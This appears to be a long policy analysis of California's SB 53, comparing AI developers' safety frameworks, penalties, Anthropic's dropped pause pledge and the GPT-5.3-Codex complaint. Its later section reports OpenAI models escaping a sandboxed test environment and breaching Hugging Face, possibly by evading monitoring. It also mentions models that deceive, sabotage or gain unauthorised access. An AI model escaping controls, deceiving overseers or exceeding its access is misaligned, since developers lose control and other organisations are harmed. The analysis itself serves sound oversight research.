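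One event can also breach several duties. A company that skips a test and then reports that it passed has violated its framework and made a false statement. If the false result replaces one the act required in the transparency report, the Attorney General might also charge the company with publishing a non-compliant document. The penalty section is unchanged in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), so only a court is likely to settle how to count violations.

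Even the higher totals are small for the biggest developers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 53 minutes. A court would have to find 100 violations, and impose the maximum for each, to take 1% of that revenue. Google and Microsoft each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or $1 million every few minutes at most.

Whether a penalty deters a company also depends on how much the company would gain by breaking its promise. If a new model would bring in $500 million a year and a promised test would delay it by two weeks, skipping the test would bring in about $19 million in earlier sales. A single $1 million penalty would not deter a company that cared only about money. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which are closer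 to the gain in this example.

Companies probably worry more about the other consequences of a lawsuit than about the size of the fine. A lawsuit would let the Attorney General demand internal documents, and a finding that a company had lied about safety could damage its reputation with customers and staff. These consequences are hard to estimate, and they may matter less to a company that already has a poor reputation for safety.

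### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, are about to release models of similar ability. Alder's framework promises that ten biologists will each spend 40 hours trying to get every new model to help them make a weapon. Birch's framework promises "appropriate testing" for biological risks. Both companies are in a hurry, so Alder skips its test and Birch has an engineer type a few dozen questions into the model one afternoon.

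Only Alder is clearly exposed to a penalty. To win a case against it, the Attorney General needs its framework and proof that the test didn't happen. To win against Birch, the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that an afternoon of questions was not "appropriate". The act has no standard for judging this, and Birch could probably find an expert to defend its test. Yet the public is hardly safer with Birch's model than with Alder's. If Alder had used eight biologists instead of ten, it would have done 320 hours of expert testing and still be in breach, while Birch would have a reasonable defence.

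Before Alder's next release, its lawyers could solve the problem by changing the promise to "expert testing where appropriate". SB 1047 raised a similar worry, but it had two safeguards that SB 53 lacks. It required protocols to be clear enough for an outsider to check, and a court could have counted a poor protocol against its developer.

Defenders of the act can reply that it limits what Birch can write. A framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the use of third parties, and describe "how" the company approaches each one. The Attorney General could argue that "appropriate testing" does not describe an approach, which would make the framework non-compliant. That argument is plausible, but no court has ruled on it. It also fits badly with a summary by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, who wrote that developers must explain "whether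 and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, ARI may be right that a company could comply by announcing that it does "essentially nothing".

The transparency report is a better safeguard against vague frameworks. When Birch releases its model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results. If it admits that one engineer spent an afternoon on them, journalists and customers can compare that with what other companies do. If it claims to have tested the model rigorously, it risks breaking the rule on false statements, and it would find it hard to argue that it made the claim in good faith after only an afternoon of questions. The false-statement rule may therefore be more useful against companies with vague frameworks than the duty to comply. However, the report only has to contain summaries, and Birch could write one that reveals little.

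Reputation also gives companies a reason to be specific. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when it affects hiring or relations with regulators. Alder would attract attention if it deleted a detailed test from its framework, because the act requires it to publish and justify the change. A company writing its first framework has no published tests to delete, so newcomers probably have the strongest incentive to be vague.

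The low penalty cap also weakens the incentive to avoid specific promises, since breaking one exposes Alder only to a fine it can easily afford. Raising the cap without setting a standard for the promises would deter violations more, but it would also give lawyers more reason to remove promises from the framework.

### How specific the enforceable text is

Stelling and colleagues, most of them researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much the frameworks commit companies to. In a study first published in December 2025, they scored 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored "we may consider" lower than "we will".

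The 12 frameworks' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. A framework combining the best provisions of all 12 would score 54%. Many low scores therefore reflect companies' choices, since another company had already made a stronger commitment.

These results are consistent with how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks cover the act's ten subjects, because the act requires a company to describe its approach to each subject, while the study also assessed how firm and complete the commitments are. A framework can therefore satisfy most of SB 53 and still contain little that the Attorney General could enforce.

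The frameworks were relatively firm about who decides whether to develop and release a model, and 10 of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for their approval procedures. The frameworks were much weaker on how much risk is too much. Every company scored below 25% on defining the level of risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most also worded their commitments to pause in ways that left them discretion. It would therefore be far easier for the Attorney General to show that a company skipped a required sign-off than that it released a model it should have held back.

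Some companies had also made their frameworks less specific. In February 2025 xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but its August version dropped that commitment and mostly replaced "would" with "may". Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. Version 3 refers only to "historical rates". Both companies made these changes before Newsom signed SB 53, but the bill was already public. Their lawyers may have had it in mind, though comparing the texts can't show why the companies made the changes.

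The scores measure more than vagueness, because companies also lost points for lacking practices such as internal audits and a dedicated risk executive, however clearly they wrote. The researchers acknowledged that their benchmark was aspirational, that scoring involved judgement, and that they assessed documents rather than what companies did. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

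Anthropic's 34% score may not apply to the text a court would read. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, not the separate Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025, because they considered the policy more comprehensive. If the state can enforce only the compliance framework, Anthropic's legally binding commitments would probably score lower than 34%.

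### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of SB 53's approach argue that the field has no agreed standards to write into law. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, praises the act for leaving companies room to experiment while giving lawmakers information they can use to write better rules later. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) argues that the act also requires openness from companies that had not followed best practice, such as xAI. Tran notes that some opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53, including Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI.

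Some in the industry thought even disclosure went too far. The Consumer Technology Association urged Newsom to veto the bill, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The Reason Foundation worries, more mildly, that quarterly summaries could become a formality that buries useful information unless the state analyses them.

Critics on the other side see the act as a start but say it leaves out the most important parts. ARI complains that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and sets no minimum standard for what companies promise. The act also doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use. According to ARI, Newsom himself said that the law "does a little, not enough".

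Stanford Law School's essay notes that financial reporting didn't prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels haven't solved obesity. These examples don't show that disclosure achieves nothing, since the results might have been worse without it. SB 53 also goes further than food labeling because an AI company has to do what its framework describes, while a manufacturer can print an honest label and keep selling the same sugary cereal.

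Much of the disagreement is about how quickly lawmakers can act. Collecting information first makes sense if lawmakers can learn from it and act before a catastrophe. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could tighten SB 53 fairly quickly. ARI mainly objects to copying the law at the federal level, because Congress can take years to update a law even when members broadly agree.

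The lack of agreed standards is a good reason not to set the number of biologists in law, but it doesn't justify leaving out audits. An auditor could check whether Alder ran its test without the government deciding how much testing is enough. Audits alone, though, would mostly catch companies like Alder and give them another reason to write like Birch. In the audits that legislators dropped, auditors would also have pointed out passages too unclear to check. Restoring those audits would probably do more than a higher fine to make the frameworks enforceable.

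OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, according to Tran, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked California to go beyond disclosure. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it wanted the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach other organisations' security. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. OpenAI had an interest in looking responsible after the attack, and its rivals would bear the same costs. But under its proposal, companies would have duties they could not escape by rewriting their frameworks.

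## What developers changed after SB 53 passed

Developers had three months between Newsom's signature and 1 January 2026 to prepare a framework that the Attorney General could enforce. The best-known developers already had safety policies to build on. METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety policies includes the seven developers most likely to count as large under the act: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

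A company that already had a safety policy could fill any gaps and present it as its legal framework, which seems to be roughly what xAI did. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote a second document for the law and kept the older one as a voluntary policy. The choice matters because the state can penalise a company for departing from its legal framework, but not merely for breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

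### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said the framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

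Much of this came from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The clearest addition is cyberattacks, for which version 2.2 of that policy had no threshold. The passages on sabotage and safety incidents deal with subjects that version 2.2 covered only in part.

Anthropic said the new framework would be its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

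The line between the two documents may be less clear in court. The act defines a framework by its content, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is one too. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", which would help that argument. Anthropic also puts both documents under a single heading in its public list of commitments.

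Anthropic probably has the better case. It published a separate document for the act, and it says its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for much larger dangers, such as existential threats. A company should also be able to promise the public more than the law demands without making every extra promise enforceable. But the ban on materially false statements covers anything a large developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it claimed to follow the voluntary policy while ignoring it.

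### xAI's framework

xAI (2025) last updated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the act took effect, and declares in it that the document complies with the act. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, had listed the company's August policy under a different name, the xAI Risk Management Framework.

Some of the December text evidently comes from an older document. A stray page number and a footnote numbered 1 interrupt a sentence about a biology benchmark. That footnote is now number 2, because a new footnote before it quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

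A few sentences closely match the act's ten subjects. One reads: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." It touches on two subjects, review before extensive internal use and the risk that a model evades oversight, but omits who does the review and what would make a model fail it.

xAI does commit itself to two numbers. Before it deploys a system, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The model must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally.

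These promises are unusually easy to check, but they may not be what the act means by thresholds. SB 53 requires thresholds for deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities. xAI's first number measures how well the model refuses, and its second measures how often the model lies. A model could have all the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon and still pass both tests. xAI also runs benchmarks of dangerous knowledge, including one on practical virology, but sets no score that would trigger a response. It says it plans to add more thresholds.

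xAI's framework is weakest on emergencies. If xAI learns of an imminent threat, under the framework it "may" notify law enforcement, block the accounts involved and temporarily shut down the system. SB 53's reporting deadlines apply to xAI whatever its framework contains, but it would be hard to argue that xAI had breached the framework by leaving a dangerous system running.

### OpenAI's framework

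OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is both the company's declared frontier AI framework under the act and its public summary for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The new document fills some of the gaps in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. It describes an incident response plan that covers the act's critical safety incidents, and it commits OpenAI to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. It also has three risk tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of that scale exploratory. OpenAI still doesn't define when a modified model needs a new transparency report. It only lists circumstances that might lead it to update an old one, and some of those apply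 just to models covered by EU law.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it describes its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Attorney General would struggle to prove such a judgment wrong.

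The Frontier Governance Framework omits some of the older policy's firmer language, including its rule to halt development of models with Critical abilities. It allows continued development when risk is acceptable but does not state that development must otherwise stop. OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.

### The other large developers

Google DeepMind had updated its framework shortly before Newsom signed the bill, and Meta's policy dates from July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta's policy was already called the Frontier AI Framework, so the name isn't evidence that Meta revised it for the law. METR's list of published policies also includes Microsoft and Amazon, but it doesn't show whether these four companies use those policies to comply with SB 53 or have separate documents.

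| Developer | Policy before the act took effect | Document for SB 53 | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Separate document; adds cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Separate document; adds incident response, omits the rule to halt development |
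| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 2025 | New name on a document that reuses older text |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Policies on METR's list | Not established | Not established |

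Companies have good reasons to write a separate compliance document. Their own policies were about disasters that kill thousands of people, while the act covers harm to more than 50. A company with duties in California and the EU may also want one document for both, as OpenAI did. In a client alert in the National Law Review, lawyers advised companies to treat the framework as a living document.

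The split also appeals to a company's lawyers, who can keep the legally binding text general and leave the ambitious promises in a policy that the state can't easily enforce. Nobody outside these companies can tell how much this influenced their decision. The state's power to hold a company to a promise now depends heavily on which of the two documents contains it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

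In December 2025, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". On 24 February 2026, it publicly dropped its own best-known commitment, a promise to pause if its safety measures fall behind its models, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update so far.

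The old policy required Anthropic to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but allowed an exception if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has promised to stay in line with them in some cases where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

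The gap between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for the most dangerous models. If a model could help a team backed by experts make a biological weapon far worse than past pandemics, Anthropic recommends that its developer show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. That would probably take security around SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers.

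#### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the pause might make the world less safe. The careless companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

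Anthropic also said in its announcement that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

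The company also blamed politics, saying it had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the protections that the old policy implied for future models might be impossible without government help. RAND's report on securing model weights says that SL5, its highest security level, is "currently not possible".

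The argument about competition is serious, but it doesn't fully explain the change. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a reckless rival, and the change removed the duty to wait until a rival had acted that way. The argument about ambiguity is stronger, since a promise to pause at a threshold does little if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But uncertainty can also be a reason for caution, and Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that a model needed them.

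The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still prefers an open change to a company silently breaking its promise later or rewriting the policy just before a release.

#### What SB 53 required

If the Responsible Scaling Policy is purely voluntary, the act required little of Anthropic beyond avoiding false statements about its safety practices, and the company could drop the pledge without publishing a reason.

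If the policy counts as a legal framework, Anthropic had 30 days to publish the new text and justify the change. It published the policy, a long explanation and its first Risk Report on the day the new version took effect. Under the act, the Attorney General could not have rejected the justification for being weak, so Anthropic could have dropped the pledge whether or not the policy counts as a legal framework.

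Anthropic's announcement mentioned its Frontier Compliance Framework only as part of how the company meets legal requirements, and reported no change to it. When Anthropic described that framework in December, it did not mention a commitment to pause. This suggests that the pledge to pause was only in the voluntary policy, and that the company removed it without changing the text the state can enforce.

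SB 53 eases the competitive pressure that Anthropic complained about, but only for disclosure. Because the act applies to all the large developers, a company can no longer gain an advantage by keeping its safety practices secret. It can still gain one by refusing to pause, since the act doesn't require anyone to stop. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the best solution would probably be for third parties to review every relevant developer's safety arguments and decide which ones are adequate. That would be a much stronger system than SB 53. In 2024 Anthropic had warned California against judging the quality of companies' safety plans too early.

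#### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 also contains new promises, two of which resemble provisions that Wiener cut from SB 53 in September 2025. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal model that it thinks poses significant extra risk. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that it uses for large-scale research with no human involvement. The July version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish something similar about internal use.

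In some circumstances, Anthropic must also have outside experts review the Risk Report, with little or no redaction, and publish their assessment. Unlike the audits in the July bill, the review would examine the company's reasoning as well as its procedures. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and it said in February that its models did not yet require a review.

A third addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a set of goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on. One goal is to keep central records of all its important AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments". Missing one would embarrass the company but would not by itself break the law.

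The Responsible Scaling Policy therefore became more open but less binding. Anthropic now discloses more about its risks than SB 53 requires, but it makes fewer commitments that readers can hold it to.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of a breach came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

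Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

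OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tested GPT-5.3-Codex for long-range autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

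The Midas Project replied that OpenAI admits it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, and that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

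#### How a court might see it

The Attorney General would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework in February. OpenAI did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May. In the exchange that Nolan describes, OpenAI did not dispute that the Preparedness Framework was its legal framework, but argued about what the document meant and said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

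The dispute would then depend on the meaning of one clause. A court might give OpenAI some leeway because the company wrote the text and knows what it intended. Or it might hold OpenAI responsible for the unclear wording, especially since the public relies on the text. SB 53 doesn't specify which approach courts should take.

OpenAI clarified the clause in a safety report on one model. If the report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing further to publish. But if it narrowed the promise, that was a material change, and SB 53 requires the company to publish the modified framework with a justification. In that case the note in the report would be a poor substitute, because someone who read only the framework would not learn that the promise had narrowed.

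The facts are also hard to check from outside. The Preparedness Framework ties the misalignment safeguards to "large-scale internal deployment", so the Attorney General would need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff and systems used the model and what protections were in place.

OpenAI's concession that the text is ambiguous could help it against a charge of making a false statement, but not against a charge of failing to follow its framework. The complaint looks strong enough to justify an investigation but not to predict the outcome, and OpenAI holds most of the relevant evidence.

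Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI is in much the same position as the invented company Alder, because the Midas Project would have had no complaint if OpenAI had not written a specific clause on misalignment safeguards.

The Frontier Governance Framework contains no equivalent clause. In it, OpenAI promises to use "appropriate safety mitigations", so a watchdog would find it harder to make the same complaint about a later model. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the general wording, including the need for the same document to satisfy EU rules. The clause remains in a policy that OpenAI now distinguishes from its legal framework.

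The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The reported claims in the state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI are based on other laws, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has not yet produced a ruling on how precisely companies must follow their own frameworks.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of incident reporting

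It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI models escaped an offline test environment. Many people would expect a catastrophic-risk law to cover such an event.

Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Public accounts of the attack describe a break-in to computer systems, not deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

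The attack could still count if a model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state would have a good argument on risk, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The Hugging Face attack involved both, although not at a catastrophic scale.

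Whether the models used deception is harder to determine. The state could call it deception if they concealed their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI could say they deceived no one if they escaped through a gap that nobody was watching. The distinction hardly matters for public safety, since an undetected escape is dangerous either way.

OpenAI might also rely on the exception for tests designed to provoke the behaviour, but that argument looks weak. A test of hacking skill is not designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exception should not cover a model that does so during the test. If it did, companies would not have to report some of the most informative warning signs, because many of them appear during testing.

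A cautious company would report the attack anyway, because the report is short and confidential, while failing to report a qualifying incident could bring a penalty of up to $1 million and a damaging lawsuit. But this reasoning works only if the company believes the state would eventually find out, and the company could argue that, under the definition, it didn't have to report the attack.

#### Whether the state received a report

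Public records don't show whether OpenAI reported the attack, because incident reports are confidential. The Attorney General's subpoena doesn't show this either, since a different office receives the reports and a short report would not have given investigators the evidence they needed.

The state might also have learned of the attack from OpenAI's regular summaries of risk from internal use. OpenAI would find it difficult to write an honest summary covering July without mentioning the attack. The schedule and contents of these summaries are also confidential.

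#### OpenAI's own promises

The state has a more promising route through OpenAI's framework than through the definition of an incident. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework about six weeks before the attack. The framework states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a closed environment with limited outgoing connections. OpenAI also promises to triage and investigate potential safety incidents, and to analyse whether it has to report them.

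The state could ask whether OpenAI did these things. OpenAI could reply that it had a closed environment and restricted connections, but the models got around them. That would be a good defence if OpenAI had promised only to have such protections, but a poor one if it had configured them badly. The framework doesn't specify how strong the sandbox had to be, so a court would have to decide how much failure the promise allows.

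OpenAI's promise to investigate is easier to test. Its incident plan uses broader definitions than the act, so a breach of another company's systems could trigger an internal investigation even if the law did not require OpenAI to report it. If OpenAI had ignored the warning signs, the Attorney General could argue that it broke its framework without proving that the models deceived anyone.

The same problem would arise with other breaches of outside systems. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) mention models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. An intrusion that exposes private data would usually fall outside the act's definition if it injured nobody and involved no deception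 of the developer.

### What California still has to build

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and risk summaries, mainly deals with disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It now also has to recognise which of a company's technical claims about an AI model are cause for concern.

Singer and colleagues published their report on 10 November 2026 as a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. They describe the act as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may expose the public to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence that improves the next set of rules.

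More than ten months after the act took effect, they still described basic choices as decisions for the start of implementation, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

The most pressing question is how detailed the frameworks should be, because the compliance documents leave so much to the companies' judgement. No state official approves the frameworks, so California can influence their level of detail mainly through informal guidance, the cases the Attorney General chooses to bring, or changes to the law. A case against a vague framework would probably teach companies more than guidance would, because it would show them the least detail a court will accept.

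Officials may miss an important incident report if they receive many minor ones, but they may never receive it if the law defines incidents too narrowly. Singer and colleagues say California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to think the current definition doesn't guarantee this, although outsiders can't know how companies have interpreted the definition so far because the reports are confidential.

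They also want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the people and organisations who can test models and check companies' claims. Because the legislature dropped mandatory audits, firms have less reason to train auditors. Officials who receive a company's risk summary may therefore have no independent expert to ask whether its conclusions are sound.

Another gap concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate the research that produces better AI systems. Much of the danger would arise inside a company before it released anything, so transparency reports might come too late. The confidential summaries of internal use are the act's best way to spot it, but a lot could change in the three months between them.

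The state has started to gain some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group behind SB 53, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The law covers both companies. Singer helped write the working group's report. Because several of the people involved had a stake in the approach succeeding, their list of its gaps is more convincing than their praise.

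Singer and colleagues conclude that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American rules for advanced AI. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. What California learns from its first reports could shape those laws too, though most of that evidence is confidential for now.

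## Were the frameworks written in expectation of law?

Anthropic and xAI wrote their December 2025 frameworks to comply with SB 53. The earlier frameworks are harder to explain, because all twelve companies on METR's list published one before any American statute required it. The table lists first frameworks and major revisions alongside the public events that might have prompted them.

| Date | Company frameworks | Public events |
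|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | | Sam Altman of OpenAI asks US senators to scrutinise large AI companies |
| July 2023 | | The White House announces companies' voluntary commitments |
| 13 September 2023 | | Wiener unveils SB 294, the outline of a safety bill |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | The UK government reports on its plans for the Bletchley summit |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish safety policies at the UK's request | The UK publishes safety guidance |
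| 1–2 November 2023 | | Bletchley summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (Beta) | |
| 7 February 2024 | | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, first version | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| By July 2024 | Magic: AGI Readiness Policy | |
| 29 September 2024 | | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic: version 2.0 | |
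| January–March 2025 | First frameworks from seven or eight companies; Google DeepMind's second version; Anthropic's version 2.1 | Wiener introduces SB 53 without a framework duty (January); Paris summit (February) |
| April–May 2025 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2; Anthropic: version 2.2 | |
| July 2025 | Meta: version 1.1 | Wiener adds frameworks to SB 53; the EU publishes its code of practice |
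| August 2025 | xAI: Risk Management Framework | |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind: version 3.0 (22nd) | Newsom signs SB 53 (29th) |
| December 2025 | Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework (19th); xAI: Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (30th) | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |

Anthropic lists the date of each version of its policy. The figure of "seven or eight" for early 2025 is an inference. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, and Bengio and colleagues wrote that companies had announced more than half of the twelve that year, which means at least seven. The number cannot be higher than eight because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had all published theirs by July 2024.

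### Four reasons to publish a framework

A company may write a safety framework because it expects a law and wants its staff and procedures ready. It may want to influence legislators, by giving them a model to copy or by persuading them that no law is needed. It may have promised a government to publish one. Or it may have reasons of its own, such as fear of what its models could do, pressure from employees, or a wish to look more careful than its rivals.

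These reasons predict different things about when companies publish, what they write, who joins late, and what happens when a law becomes less likely.

| Reason | Timing | Content | Late adopters | If a law becomes less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness for a law | After a bill appears, before it takes effect | Follows the bill's duties | Companies the bill would cover | Work slows and companies drop costly promises |
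| Influence on a law | While legislators are still drafting | A text that legislators could copy, or just enough to make a law look unnecessary | Companies that want to make the same argument | A company that wanted to prevent the law relaxes; one that wanted to shape it keeps lobbying |
| Promise to governments | Just before the deadline | Follows the promise, and is thin where the promise is vague | Signatories in any country | Little change while governments keep asking |
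| The company's own motives | When its models or its rivals give it a reason | Fits the company's own tests and worries | Companies whose silence has become embarrassing | Little change |

The predictions are loose because one company can have several reasons for writing a framework. Its policy staff may hope to influence California law while researchers on the same project worry about biological weapons.

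### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published its policy almost five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so it was not responding to that bill, but it could have been responding to earlier signs that governments were about to act. Altman told senators in May 2023 that there needed to be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for regulating the most capable models. The EU was hurrying to extend its draft AI Act to generative models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

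The White House commitments of July 2023 were another sign. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) notes that companies promised, among other things, to test their systems for self-replication. Anthropic's autonomy threshold covered much the same danger two months later. But Anthropic also planned to pause training if a result was alarming, whereas a promise to test a model doesn't commit a company to any response.

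The closest match came from California, where Senator Scott Wiener unveiled SB 294 on 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic published its policy. The bill would have required AI labs to "practice responsible scaling". According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, developers would have had to disclose which risks they tested for, how they planned to improve the tests, what they would do if they saw signs of danger, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new abilities. A reviewing body would have assessed these plans and carried out audits as needed.

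SB 294 was an intent bill, a short outline that lawmakers use to collect comments before they write a full text. TIME reported that Wiener planned to have the details ready by January 2024 and that the bill could become law no earlier than the beginning of 2025. He had not yet chosen a computing threshold or an agency to enforce the rules.

In September 2023, a company could reasonably expect that California might require something like a scaling policy in about sixteen months. But Anthropic's leaders spent months drafting theirs, so they must have started well before Senator Scott Wiener published his outline. They could have been preparing for SB 294 only if they had heard about it in advance. That is possible, since Wiener's office said he had consulted industry experts, but it named no companies.

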